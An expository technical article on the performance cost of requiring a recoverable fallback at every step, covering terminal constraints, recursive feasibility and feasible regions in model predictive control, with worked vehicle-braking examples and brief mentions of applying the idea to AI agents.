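# The performance cost of keeping a fallback available at every step

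## What the requirement is and how its cost is counted

Some systems may take a step only if a safe way out will still exist when the step is done. Drivers in Britain follow a similar rule. Rule 126 of the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* tells them to go at a speed that lets them "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear". The rule rarely limits speed on a straight road in daylight, but it does on a bend between hedges. Suppose a driver takes one second to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. With 40 metres of clear road in view, the car can go no faster than about 64 km/h. With 20 metres in view, the limit is about 40 km/h, even if the road round the bend is empty nearly every day of the year. The driver gives up speed on all those days to be able to stop in time on the day a tractor is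 standing there.

Engineers apply the same rule to drones, self-driving cars, airliners and crewed rockets, and some developers now want it for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. A *fallback* is a course of action, ready now, that brings the system to an acceptable state if the main plan fails. A *segment* is the part of a plan that the system carries out before its next check or round of planning. A *recoverable endpoint* is a state at the end of a segment from which a fallback still exists. Under the rule, a segment may start only if its endpoint is recoverable. For the driver, the fallback is to brake to a halt, and the segment is the time until they next look at the road.

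The acceptable state does not have to be a standstill. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control*, define safety as the ability to complete one of several alternative missions after abandoning the primary one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent's own context, which can always be cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which can be only partly undone. Some actions have no exact inverse but can be compensated for, as when a refund makes up for a mistaken charge. A checkpoint, or saved state, is also only part of a fallback. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) requires a recovery decision to cover both where to return to and what to do from there, such as retrying, replanning or handing the problem to a person.

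Whether a fallback exists also depends on which events one considers possible. The Highway Code has a strict rule for following another car, never to get closer than the overall stopping distance, and a looser one for fast roads, to leave a gap of at least two seconds. At 70 mph, two seconds is about 63 metres, while the car in the example above needs about 100 metres to stop. The two-second gap is enough if the car in front brakes to a halt normally, but too short if it hits something and stops dead. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) makes a similar choice for self-driving cars whose view is blocked by a bus or truck. Its guarantee covers hidden road users who obey the traffic rules.

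### Planning, replanning and not getting stuck

Much of the exact work on this rule comes from *predictive control* (in full, model predictive control, or MPC). A predictive controller measures the state of the system, computes the cheapest plan for a fixed time ahead, carries out the first part of that plan, then measures and plans again. How far ahead each plan looks is its *horizon*, which engineers count in steps or seconds. In the notation of Grüne, in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, a plan of $N$ steps from state $x_0$ has the cost

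$$J_N(x_0,u) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \ell(x(j),u(j)) + F(x(N)),$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of one step and $F$ is an optional charge for the state in which the plan ends. The controller minimises this sum subject to its constraints, such as limits on the motors or a ban on hitting walls.

Replanning lets the controller correct for surprises, but it can also lead through a series of valid plans to a state from which no valid plan exists. For example, a car that plans two seconds ahead but needs five seconds to stop can make one collision-free plan after another until none is left. Control engineers therefore look for *recursive feasibility*, the property that if a valid plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. In Grüne's formulation, there is a set of states from which the planning problem always has a solution, and the first move of the best plan from any state in the set leads to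 another state in the set.

One way to keep a fallback available at every step is to require each plan to end in a state from which the system can recover. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), each plan for a car has an intended part, which lasts until the next round of planning, and a fail-safe part, which leads from there to a safe state. The planner verifies both before the car moves. If the next round produces no new plan that passes, the car follows the fail-safe part it already has. By induction, the car always has a verified fallback, because it starts with one and at every step either gets a new one or uses the old one.

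The same construction also works when the computer is slow. In *Technical Report* (2019), on fast quadrotor flight, the drone has a fixed time to find a new safe plan. If it hasn't found one by then, it flies the rest of the old plan, which ends in a stationary hover from which it can land vertically.

The fallback has to end somewhere the system can stay. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), on flight planning for several aircraft, calls this place a backup set. It is a subset of the safe states, paired with a backup controller that keeps the aircraft inside it for all later time. The terminal set in predictive control does the same job. The viability kernel is the largest set of states from which a system can obey its constraints forever. All of this assumes that the model is close enough to the real system, since a fallback computed for dry asphalt may not exist on ice.

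### Why a single plan never gets better and a whole run sometimes does

Take all the plans open to a controller from its present state, and strike out those whose segment ends in an unrecoverable state. The best of the remaining plans was already on the original list. So the best plan under the rule can equal the best plan without it and can never beat it. For costs,

$$\min_{u \in U_{\text{rule}}} J(u) \;\ge\; \min_{u \in U} J(u) \quad \text{whenever } U_{\text{rule}} \subseteq U,$$

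and the two sides are equal only if some best plan already had a recoverable endpoint. The same holds for any added constraint, however clever, as long as the cost function and the horizon stay the same and the planner really finds the best plan. (A planner that searches badly might do better with fewer plans to search, but that is a fact about the search.)

The inequality compares predictions over one horizon, but a run consists of many segments, and the sum omits whatever comes after the horizon. For example, a delivery robot that plans two steps ahead reaches a fork. It can take a smooth one-way corridor at a cost of 1 per step, or a rough road at 2 per step that reaches the goal after six steps. The corridor ends after two steps at a locked door, where the robot must wait for someone to carry it back to the fork, at a cost of 20.

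Without the rule, the robot chooses the corridor because its planned cost is 2, compared with 4 for the road. The full run then costs 34, made up of 2 for the corridor, 20 for the rescue and 12 for the road. The rule excludes the corridor because nothing the robot can do from inside it leads anywhere acceptable, so the run costs 12. The rule therefore raised the cost of the first plan by 2 but lowered the cost of the run by 22. It helped because it added information about the corridor that the short plan left out. With a horizon of three steps, the plan would have included the cost of the rescue, and the robot would have taken the road without the rule.

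Grüne gives the general version for controllers that steer a system to a desired resting point. Here $V_N$ is the predicted cost of the best $N$-step plan, $V_\infty$ is the lowest cost that any controller could achieve over an endless run, and $J^{cl}$ is the actual cost of the run under the predictive controller. With no conditions on where plans end, $V_N \le V_\infty$. The prediction leaves out everything past the horizon, so the actual cost can be much higher. With suitable conditions on the endpoint, $J^{cl} \le V_N$, so the actual cost never exceeds the first plan's predicted cost.

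The second inequality follows from extending the old plan. After each step, the rest of that plan is still available, and one can add a step that stays inside the safe set. If the cost $F$ assigned to the final state is high enough to cover the added step, the new plan's predicted cost is below the old one's by at least the cost of the step just taken. Summing these reductions over the run shows that the total cost is at most the first prediction. That prediction may itself be poor, however. Grüne notes that under these conditions $V_N$ can be well above $V_\infty$, though the gap closes as the horizon grows.

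Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023), in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, give a comparable result for costs such as energy or lost production. With the right endpoint conditions, the long-run average cost is no worse than that of holding the system at its best steady state (the best fixed operating point), which is a modest benchmark. They find it difficult to say in general whether a controller does better with or without endpoint conditions. Without them, a controller with a short horizon can perform very badly, and even simple water tanks can become unstable, but restricting the endpoint can also severely limit performance.

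### The forms the cost takes

The most direct cost is the loss of options. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021) describes a controller that plans for both the task and a possible emergency, and both plans must begin with the same first move. When the emergency plan has room to spare, the controller uses the best first move for the task. When that move would make the emergency plan unsafe, the controller must choose one that suits both plans, and the vehicle follows its intended path less closely. So the cost can be zero for long stretches and then large for a few seconds.

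A car that keeps a fallback available mostly loses the option of higher speeds. An airliner that has to stay within reach of an airport may fly a longer path, and a crewed rocket carries the mass of an escape system on every flight, whether or not it is used. The fallback also takes computation. In *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026), designers choose the horizon of the main plan for performance, but the horizon of the fallback has to be long enough to reach a safe resting state. How fast the vehicle can stop therefore sets a minimum amount of computation. Someone also has to design the fallback and prove that it works. An AI agent may have to wait while people read and approve its request. Even a perfect rollback does not recover the computation and time already spent, which *Revisable by Design* treats as sunk.

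The loss in performance depends on the planner as well as the rule. The survey *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive methods, which switch to a fallback after a problem appears, from proactive ones, which plan for several possible futures before anyone knows which will occur. Nyberg and colleagues argue that the main planner has to take the safety check into account from the start. Otherwise the check keeps intervening, and the ride is safe but jerky and slow.

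These costs arise at different times. Lower speed and extra mass affect every run, or nearly every run. The design work is done once, so its cost can be spread over all later runs. Using the fallback also has a cost, and some uses will be false alarms. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* describes a trade-off between comfort during the fail-safe manoeuvre and the chance of having to switch to it. A gentle stop takes more road, so the planner will more often fail to find room for one.

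Keeping a fallback available helps only on the rare run that goes wrong. A test in which nothing goes wrong therefore measures the full loss in performance and none of the benefit, while a collection of accident reports overstates the benefit relative to the loss.

### When a fallback pays for itself

Let $p$ be the probability that the main plan fails on a given run, $L$ the loss from such a failure with no fallback, and $D$ the amount by which a fallback reduces that loss. Let $c$ be the cost per run of keeping the fallback, including its share of the design work and the average cost of false alarms. Without the fallback the expected cost of failure is $pL$. With it, the operator pays $c + p(L-D)$. The fallback pays when

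$$pD > c,$$

or, put differently, when failures are more frequent than $c/D$. If the fallback costs 1% of what a run is worth and saves a hundred times what a run is worth, it breaks even at one failure in 10,000 runs.

Suppose the robot's corridor door is usually open, with the goal right behind it. On an ordinary run, the corridor then costs 2 and the road costs 12, so $c$ is 10. A locked door raises the corridor's cost from 2 to 34, and the rule avoids all of that increase, so $D$ is 32. Keeping the robot out of the corridor lowers the average cost only if somebody locks the door on more than about 31% of runs.

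American courts have used a closely related condition since *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand held that an owner must take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the injury. The case concerned the barge *Anna C*, which broke loose from a Manhattan pier with five other barges in January 1944 and drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller punctured the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore since the evening before, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

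Hand separated the damage an attendant could have prevented from the damage he could not. An attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so the owner recovered the collision damage in full. He could have called the tugs to prevent the sinking, so the owner bore a third of that damage. The sinking damage is $D$, and it is smaller than $L$. Hand also considered the burden of keeping someone aboard, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court required an attendant during daylight working hours, in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, and left open whether one had to be aboard at night.

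The condition does not account for ruin, because it averages over many runs and an operator put out of business by the first failure has no later runs. At one ruinous failure per thousand runs, the chance of getting through a thousand runs is about 37%. Adding the value of all the lost future runs to $D$ raises it a great deal, but people disagree about whether some losses, especially deaths, should be given any finite value. The condition also does not account for who bears the loss, and an operator who bears $c$ while strangers would suffer most of $L$ has a weaker reason to keep the fallback.

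Uncertainty about $p$ doesn't matter for a single run if the operator cares only about expected cost, because only the average estimate of $p$ enters the formula. But a decent estimate is hard to get. A system that fails once in a hundred runs will still produce 300 clean runs in a row about one time in twenty. In the example with a break-even point of one in 10,000, ruling out a higher failure rate with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs. The operator sees $c$ every day and may never have seen a failure, so it is easy to treat $p$ as zero. If thousands of copies of the same system are running, an error in the estimate affects all of them at once.

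The strict rule does not use $p$, so it does not depend on an estimate. Zheng and colleagues apply this rule to a car that might cut in ahead. Until its driver commits one way or the other, the planner has to keep a response ready for both outcomes, however likely a cut-in is estimated to be. In practice they do allow a threshold, such as treating the matter as settled once one outcome is more than 95% likely. The guarantee then depends on how accurate that probability estimate is.

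## How terminal constraints shrink what a predictive controller can do

In predictive control, the strict rule becomes a *terminal constraint*, which requires each plan to end inside a chosen safe set, the terminal set. The controller can't operate from states where no plan can meet this constraint, even if those states are safe. The number of safe states lost this way depends mostly on the size of the terminal set and the length of the horizon.

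### The standard problem, and a vehicle facing a wall

A controller with a horizon of $N$ steps, starting from state $x_0$, minimises the planned cost $J_N(x_0,u)$ given earlier, subject to

$$x(0)=x_0,\quad x(j+1)=f(x(j),u(j)),\quad x(j)\in X,\quad u(j)\in U,\quad x(N)\in X_f .$$

Here $f$ is the model that predicts the next state, $X$ is the set of permitted states and $U$ is the set of permitted inputs. $X_f$ is the terminal set, and $F$ is the terminal cost, the penalty on the plan's final state.

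The designer also needs a fallback controller $\kappa$, a fixed rule that gives an input for every state in the terminal set. Köhler and colleagues set out the usual conditions. For every $x$ in $X_f$,

$$x\in X,\;\; \kappa(x)\in U, \qquad f(x,\kappa(x))\in X_f, \qquad F(f(x,\kappa(x))) \le F(x)-\ell(x,\kappa(x)).$$

In words, the fallback obeys the constraints and keeps the system inside the terminal set, and the terminal cost falls at each step by at least the cost of that step. The condition on the terminal cost gives the performance bound described earlier and does not affect safety.

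Suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance to the wall, $d$, and its speed, $v$. It can brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it can't reverse, and $d$ must never fall below zero. It replans every half second and plans 5 seconds ahead, so $N$ is 10. The terminal set contains every state in which the vehicle is stationary. The fallback is then to keep the brakes on, which leaves the vehicle where it is and breaks no constraint.

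### Why one valid plan guarantees the next

Suppose the controller has a valid plan $u(0),\dots,u(N-1)$, which takes the system through $x(1), x(2), \dots$ to a final state $x(N)$ in the terminal set. The controller applies $u(0)$, and the system arrives at $x(1)$. Now drop the first input from the old plan and append one step of the fallback:

$$u(1),\; u(2),\; \dots,\; u(N-1),\; \kappa(x(N)).$$

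All but the last of these inputs lead through $x(2),\dots,x(N)$, which the controller has already checked. The last input is permitted and leads to another state in $X_f$, because $x(N)$ was in $X_f$ and the fallback keeps the system there. So the shifted plan is valid from $x(1)$. The same argument works at every later step, which proves recursive feasibility.

For the vehicle at 10 m/s, the only valid plan is to brake at full strength for 5 seconds. Half a second later, 4.5 seconds of braking remain, and the controller extends the plan with half a second of standing still.

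The proof needs a valid plan at each step, but not necessarily the best one. Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, point out that the guarantee holds even if the solver runs out of time or gets stuck in a local optimum, as long as each search starts from the shifted plan. The proof assumes an exact model, full measurement of the state and no disturbances. It also assumes that a valid plan exists at the start, so the terminal constraint rules out starting states from which no plan can satisfy it.

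### The feasible region

The *feasible region* is the set of states from which a valid plan exists. These are the states that can reach the terminal set in $N$ steps without breaking a constraint. Limon, Alamo and Camacho (2005), in *Enlarging the domain of attraction of MPC controllers*, describe how to build it backwards. Start with $R_0 = X_f$ and repeat

$$R_i=\{x\in X :\; f(x,u)\in R_{i-1} \text{ for some } u\in U\}.$$

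After $N$ rounds, $R_N$ is the feasible region.

Enlarging the terminal set never shrinks the feasible region, because any plan that ends in the smaller set also ends in the larger one. Lengthening the horizon never shrinks the region either. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves this by appending fallback steps to a valid plan until it has the new length. The longer plan is also valid because the fallback never leaves the terminal set.

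The feasible region always lies inside the viability kernel. From any state in the region, the system can obey its constraints forever by following its plan to the terminal set and then using the fallback. But the kernel can also contain states outside the feasible region, even with a very long horizon. For example, a fixed-wing drone can circle for as long as it has power, but if its plans must end with the drone stationary in the air, it has no valid plan of any length.

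The vehicle needs $v/2$ seconds and $v^2/4$ metres to stop from speed $v$. The viability kernel is therefore every state with

$$\frac{v^2}{4} \le d .$$

With 1,000 metres clear before the wall, the vehicle can safely travel at up to 63 m/s. The terminal constraint also requires that it can stop within 5 seconds, so the feasible region contains no speed above 10 m/s, however far away the wall is. The constraint removes no states within 25 metres of the wall, because the vehicle has to be below 10 m/s there anyway.

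A longer horizon brings some of these states back. The table counts all safe combinations of speed and distance with up to 1,000 metres clear.

| Horizon | Highest speed with 1,000 m clear | Share of safe states that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | 10 m/s | 24% |
| 10 s | 20 m/s | 46% |
| 20 s | 40 m/s | 82% |
| 32 s | 63 m/s | 100% |

The cruising speed is a little lower than the value in the table. At exactly 10 m/s the vehicle has to start braking at once, so the fastest speed it can hold for half a second and still stop in time is 9 m/s. Starting from rest, it takes about 116 seconds to cover 1,000 metres and stop at the wall, compared with about 45 seconds for a vehicle that could use every safe state.

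The other remedy is to enlarge the terminal set. If plans may end at any speed up to 5 m/s, provided the vehicle can still stop before the wall, the fallback is to brake at full strength, which keeps the vehicle inside this set. The speed limit then rises from 10 to 15 m/s with the same 5-second horizon. The largest possible terminal set contains every state from which the vehicle can stop in time, which is every state with $v^2/4 \le d$. A plan may then end at 50 m/s if at least 625 metres of road remain. With this set, the feasible region equals the viability kernel, so the constraint removes no safe state, even with a horizon of a single step. The vehicle lost most of its speed range because the terminal set was small and the horizon was short, neither of which is necessary for keeping a fallback available.

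### A single endpoint or a region around it

The smallest useful terminal set is a single resting state. It meets the conditions with almost no design work, since the fallback is to stay put and the terminal cost is zero. Köhler and colleagues find it attractive when the target changes during operation, but they also report a small feasible region and generally worse control. In the vehicle example, if every plan has to end at one parking spot just in front of the wall, a vehicle that starts from rest and has to stop again can cover only 12.5 metres in 5 seconds. A vehicle parked 1,000 metres away would therefore have no valid plan, although its state is about as safe as possible.

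Chen and Allgöwer replaced the single endpoint with a region around it. Their method linearizes the system near the target, designs a linear feedback, and computes a matrix $P$ such that $x^{T}Px$ is at least the cost of using that feedback forever. This expression becomes the terminal cost, and the terminal set is the ellipse $x^{T}Px\le\alpha$, with $\alpha$ as large as the designer can justify.

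One example is an unstable system with two states and one input, where the terminal set is an ellipse whose area is proportional to $\alpha$. The limits on the input alone would have allowed $\alpha = 12.5$. But the feedback also has to work on the real, nonlinear system, and a simple bound on the nonlinearity reduced $\alpha$ to 0.025. Searching for the worst case inside the ellipse instead of using the bound justified $\alpha = 0.7$, which made the terminal set 28 times as large. The fallback was the same in both cases and worked throughout the larger ellipse, so the first set was smaller only because the proof used a looser bound.

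They then compared a controller that had to end its plan inside the ellipse, with a horizon of 1.5 time units, with one that had to end at a single point, with a horizon of 3.5. Even with the longer horizon, the single-endpoint controller had no valid plan from four of the six starting states. From the other two, it took 5,729 and 5,093 seconds to compute a run of 10 time units on the computers of the time, while the controller with the ellipse took 570 and 696 seconds. Some of that difference comes from the longer horizon, but shortening it would have made the single endpoint harder to reach. Where both controllers worked, they performed about equally well, so the drawbacks of the single endpoint were mostly fewer workable starting states and longer computing time.

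A larger ellipse can also reduce performance. Chen and Allgöwer found that the setting that gives the largest ellipse also makes $P$ large. The controller then puts so much weight on where the plan ends that performance along the way may suffer.

### Why a longer horizon is often a poor substitute

Each extra second of horizon gives the vehicle another 2 m/s, but unstable systems gain less and less from each extra step. *On Piecewise Quadratic Terminal Costs for MPC* (Mulagaleti, Houska and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a one-state system, $x^{+}=ax+u$, where $x^{+}$ is the next state and the input $u$ is bounded. If $a$ is 1.2, a deviation grows by 20% per step unless the input pushes it back. An input limited to between $-1$ and 1 cannot stop a deviation larger than 5 from growing, so the viability kernel runs from $-5$ to 5.

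With the usual linear feedback as the fallback, their formulas give a terminal set that reaches 1.26 in each direction. A horizon of 5 steps extends the feasible region to 3.50, 10 steps to 4.40, and 20 steps to 4.90. Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 steps therefore adds only about a tenth of the kernel.

Their alternative is a fallback that uses more of the input's range. They look for sets from which the system can move into a smaller copy of the same set in one step. If the copy need only be 1% smaller, the terminal set alone reaches at least 4.76 in this example. With the usual terminal set, the controller would need a horizon of 16 steps to cover as much.

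The trade-off between horizon and terminal set also affects computing time. Grammatico and Pannocchia, in *Achieving a large domain of attraction with short-horizon linear MPC*, computed a terminal set close to the largest possible one for an unstable system with two states. Whatever the horizon, it covered nearly every state that any controller could bring to the target. The basic design needed a horizon of at least 30 steps to cover 95% of them. But describing the larger set adds constraints to every planning problem, so the basic design was faster when the operator needed to cover only a modest share of these states. The design with the larger set became faster when the operator wanted to cover about 70 to 80% or more.

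### Ways to enlarge the terminal set

Limon and colleagues use a sequence of sets that the designer computes in advance. The system can reach each set from the one before it in one step, and the last is the ordinary terminal set. The first plan has to end in the largest set, the second plan in the next set, and so on down to the terminal set. On an unstable linear system with two states, five such sets let a controller with a horizon of 3 steps start from every state that would otherwise need a horizon of 8.

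They also returned to Chen and Allgöwer's system, with the same ellipse and a horizon of 3 short steps. An ordinary controller had no valid plan from any of the six starting states they plotted. With ten precomputed sets, the new controller had a valid plan from all six. An earlier method by Magni and colleagues, which simulates the fallback for another 30 steps after the plan ends, had one from four.

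These sets mainly help a system that is coming to rest. Suppose the designer of the vehicle adds 20 of them, each allowing 1 m/s more than the one before. The vehicle may then start at 30 m/s, but the permitted final speed falls by 1 m/s every half second until it reaches the old limit of 10 m/s after 10 seconds. In this example the designer could keep using the largest set, because a braking vehicle never leaves it. The general method doesn't require its sets to have that property, which makes them easier to compute.

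Brunner, Lazar and Allgöwer (2013), in *Stabilizing Linear Model Predictive Control*, build the terminal set around a path. The controller solves one long planning problem, then places scaled copies of a small terminal set along the resulting path and takes their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. In a linear system, a state halfway between two points on the path can use the average of their inputs and arrive halfway between the next two points, so a fallback exists everywhere in the hull. Their example has the same kind of dynamics as the vehicle, with a position and a speed. After the initial 10-step plan, a horizon of 1 step was enough from the same starting state, and the system followed almost the same path as with the long horizon.

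The shorter horizon made that planning problem larger, however. The ordinary 10-step problem has 10 variables, one input per step. By the paper's count, the 1-step problem has 16, because the controller must also work out where in the hull the plan ends. The 1-step problem also needs an extra matrix constraint. The method saves variables when the system has many inputs, since each step removed from the horizon then removes several variables. The set fits best near the path used to build it, and some other starting states needed longer horizons.

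Fagiano and Teel (2012), in *On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control*, let each plan end at any resting state instead of one fixed target. The vehicle's first terminal set, standing still anywhere before the wall, uses the same idea. The fallback is to stay at whichever resting state the old plan reached. To keep the system from settling somewhere poor, the controller requires each new endpoint to be no worse than the previous one and also penalizes bad endpoints. On a linear system with two states, a horizon of 3 steps was enough to cover the largest possible region, while a fixed endpoint needed at least 7.

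They also had a controller swing a pendulum from hanging down to balancing upright, using a motor too weak to lift it directly. With a fixed endpoint, the controller had no valid plan for horizons below 200 steps, or 10 seconds. With a free endpoint, 100 steps were enough, and the swing took about 12.5 seconds instead of 11. At 60 steps the controller still had a valid plan every time, but the pendulum kept repeating the same motion and never reached the top. Within 60 steps it could always reach a resting state near the bottom, but never one near the top. Recursive feasibility guarantees that the controller can keep obeying its constraints, but not that it will complete the task.

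Even if every plan must end at rest, the system itself may never come to rest, because the controller keeps replanning. Fagiano and Teel simulated a chemical reactor in which each plan had to end at a steady state, but the reactor never settled. Its flow kept switching between zero and the maximum, at an average cost of 21.14, compared with 24 at the best steady state. The requirement affected what the controller could reach within its horizon, but still allowed it to run the reactor in this lower-cost cycle.

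### Large terminal sets in high dimensions

The examples above have only one or two state variables. The vehicle's viability kernel follows directly from the formula for stopping distance, because full braking is the best emergency response in every state. If the vehicle could also steer around obstacles, the best response would depend on the state, and finding the kernel would require numerical computation.

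A direct way to do this is to lay a grid over the states and work backwards from the terminal set. With 100 values for each state, the vehicle needs 10,000 grid points. A drone modelled with 12 states (for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates) would need $10^{24}$. For linear systems, engineers can store a set as a list of flat faces instead of a grid, but the list can become very long. Grammatico and Pannocchia say their own computation is typically possible for systems with up to about four states. For nonlinear systems, Limon and colleagues note that no general procedure exists even for a single backward step. They use approximations that lie inside the true set, which keeps the guarantee but excludes some safe states at every step.

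Ellipsoids, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, are much simpler to store and compute with. With a known centre, an ellipsoid in 12 dimensions takes only 78 numbers to store. But most safe sets have corners and curved edges that an ellipsoid can't match. The largest ellipse inside a square fills 79% of it, while the largest ellipsoid inside a 12-dimensional box fills about 0.03%. The practical loss is smaller than these volumes suggest, since few systems spend much time with all their states near their limits at once, but the lost volume helps explain why simple terminal sets tend to be small.

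Köhler and colleagues describe a design for a car with five states that computes terminal sets for every path the car might have to follow. The computation took 14 minutes and had to run only once, before the drive. The car then had a suitable terminal set available even for an unexpected evasive manoeuvre. They still note that practical use is limited because this kind of design is difficult for high-dimensional systems and small terminal sets lead to poor performance. Letting the controller choose the size of the ellipsoid as part of each plan adds only one variable and can improve performance significantly. If the controller also chooses the shape, each planning problem can become much harder to solve.

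### Margins for disturbances

The proof of recursive feasibility assumed an exact model. Köhler and colleagues report that controllers with a well-designed terminal region and terminal cost can tolerate sufficiently small model errors if penalties replace the hard limits on the state. If each plan must end at a single point, the controller keeps this tolerance only if it carries out several steps of each plan before replanning.

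For larger errors, designers tighten the constraints. *Robust Steady-State-Aware Model Predictive Control for Systems with Limited Computational Resources* (2025) starts from a set that contains every deviation the disturbances can build up over time. The controller removes a margin of that size from the permitted states. It also reserves part of the input range, such as some of a motor's or brake's strength, to correct the deviations. The terminal set has to fit inside what remains, so it shrinks, and the feasible region shrinks with it.

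The size of the margin depends on how quickly the system corrects its errors. In *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026), the bound on the error, $\delta$, follows

$$\delta^{+}=\sqrt{1-\rho_c}\;\delta+L_E ,\qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad \delta_f=\frac{L_E}{1-\sqrt{1-\rho_c}} .$$

Here $L_E$ is the error that one step can add, and the square root is the fraction of the old error that remains after a step. If 90% remains, the margin settles at 10 times the one-step error, and if 99% remains, it settles at 100 times. The method builds its terminal set around a resting state at least this margin from every limit, so it cannot build the set if no such state exists.

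Suppose the vehicle's brakes can be counted on for only 1.5 m/s² on a wet road, and its sensor may overstate the distance to the wall by 20 metres. The safe states are now those with

$$\frac{v^2}{3}\le d-20 ,$$

where $d$ is the measured distance. At 1,000 metres the highest safe speed falls from 63 to 54 m/s. At 25 metres it falls from 10 to 3.9 m/s, and from 20 metres inwards the vehicle has to stand still. If plans must also end at rest within 5 seconds, the limit far from the wall drops from 10 to 7.5 m/s. A larger terminal set or a longer horizon can raise that limit back to 54 m/s at 1,000 metres, but going any faster would take stronger brakes, a drier road or a better sensor.

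## When control engineers drop the terminal constraint and what replaces it

Many predictive controllers in daily use have no terminal constraint, usually because a good terminal set is hard to build for the system being controlled. Some designers have found other ways to get the guarantee the constraint provides, and others do without the guarantee.

### Why designers leave it out

The usual design, from Chen and Allgöwer, builds a terminal set around one known resting state. Köhler and Allgöwer (2021) report in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost* that engineers often skip building this set because it is difficult, and that the simple methods for building it often give conservative results.

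Terminal constraints take more work when the target moves. A robot may have to follow a path that another program generates from camera images while the robot moves, so nobody knows the targets in advance. The terminal set also needs a target for the system's full state, while the operator may specify only an output, such as the position of a robot's hand. Köhler and colleagues add that if the system can't reach or hold the target, every guarantee based on it fails. A controller without a terminal constraint can accept the same target and, with a long enough horizon, settle near the closest resting state.

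Even a successful design usually leaves the feasible region bounded. The vehicle, for example, could not exceed 10 m/s however far it was from the wall. Köhler and colleagues note that robotics experiments with changing targets often use controllers without terminal conditions, which people tend to overlook when debating the subject.

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, are the largest users of predictive control. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, writes that most of their controllers have no terminal constraint, which is a leading researcher's judgement rather than a count of installations. Their planning problems can have hundreds of states and thousands of constraints, too many for anyone to reliably compute a terminal set with flat faces. A car maker can pay experts to perfect one controller for a whole fleet, but process plants are numerous and varied,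 and operators who are not control experts must maintain the controllers.

### How a valid plan can end in a crash

Suppose the vehicle from the previous section is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the wall. It can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 10 seconds and 100 metres to stop and cannot avoid hitting the wall. A controller that plans 3 seconds ahead with no terminal constraint still finds a valid plan, because under full braking the vehicle covers only 51 metres in that time. The plan ends 9 metres short of the wall, with the vehicle still moving at 14 m/s. A controller that planned 4 seconds ahead would find no valid plan, because the vehicle would cover 64 metres even under full braking.

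If the vehicle brakes fully from the start, the controller finds another valid plan half a second later. After 1 second, the vehicle is 41 metres from the wall and moving at 18 m/s. Even under full braking, it would travel at least 45 metres in the next 3 seconds, so the controller has no valid plan left. The vehicle hits the wall at about 13 m/s.

More generally, stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/4$ metres, but a horizon of $T$ seconds that is shorter than the stop only checks for $vT-T^2$ metres of clear road. The difference is

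$$\frac{v^2}{4}-(vT-T^2)=\left(\frac{v}{2}-T\right)^2 .$$

At 20 m/s with a 3-second horizon, the controller finds a plan at any distance from 51 metres up, although a crash is certain below 100 metres. This 49-metre difference shrinks to 25 metres with a 5-second horizon and to zero with a 10-second horizon.

A terminal constraint that required each plan to end at rest would have rejected all these doomed states. With a horizon of 3 or 5 seconds, it would also have rejected a safe state, a vehicle doing 15 m/s with 1,000 metres of clear road. Without the constraint, the controller finds a plan in both cases, so finding a plan no longer shows that the vehicle is safe.

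### When the horizon is long enough

For a vehicle with a top speed of 20 m/s, a planning horizon of 10.5 seconds can replace the terminal constraint. The longest stop takes 10 seconds, and the vehicle drives for half a second before it plans again, which leaves 10 seconds of the old plan. If the vehicle can avoid the wall for 10 seconds, it can also stop before reaching it.

Grüne's *NMPC without terminal constraints* gives the general version. A longer horizon enlarges the feasible region if there is a terminal constraint but shrinks it if there isn't, because some states allow a short valid plan but not a long one. If the region stops shrinking at a horizon of $N_0$ steps, a controller with a horizon of at least $N_0+1$ steps can follow any valid plan, even a poor one, and still have a valid plan at every later step. In one example, an object has to keep both its position and its speed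 between −1 and 1, and the controller replans every second. If the object's acceleration is at most 0.1, the region stops shrinking at 11 steps, which is close to the 10 seconds the object needs to stop from top speed.

Grüne also describes a simulated swarm of 64 points with 256 states. The points had to gather at one target and then move past three round obstacles to another. The controller planned only 6 steps of 0.02 seconds ahead and had no terminal constraint. The points had to stay at least 0.1 units apart, so they couldn't all occupy the target, and a terminal set there would have required the designer to work out their final arrangement in advance. The farthest point started about 7.6 units away and had a speed limit of 1, so a plan that ended near the target would have needed at least 350 steps.

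The short horizon probably worked because the points could brake from top speed to a stop in about 0.08 seconds, and each plan covered 0.12 seconds. Grüne conjectures that the feasible region stops shrinking here too, but did not check this rigorously. A rule that each plan must end at a standstill, anywhere in clear space, would have fitted within the same 6 steps, but a rule that it must end near a particular target would have been harder to meet.

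A long horizon can replace the terminal constraint only if something limits how long a stop can take. With a 10.5-second horizon, a terminal constraint would limit the vehicle's cruising speed to about 20 m/s. Without it, the same controller would allow 40 m/s, from which a stop takes 20 seconds, so the designer has to set a speed limit separately. In this example, dropping the constraint only saves the work of designing a terminal set and doesn't raise the safe speed.

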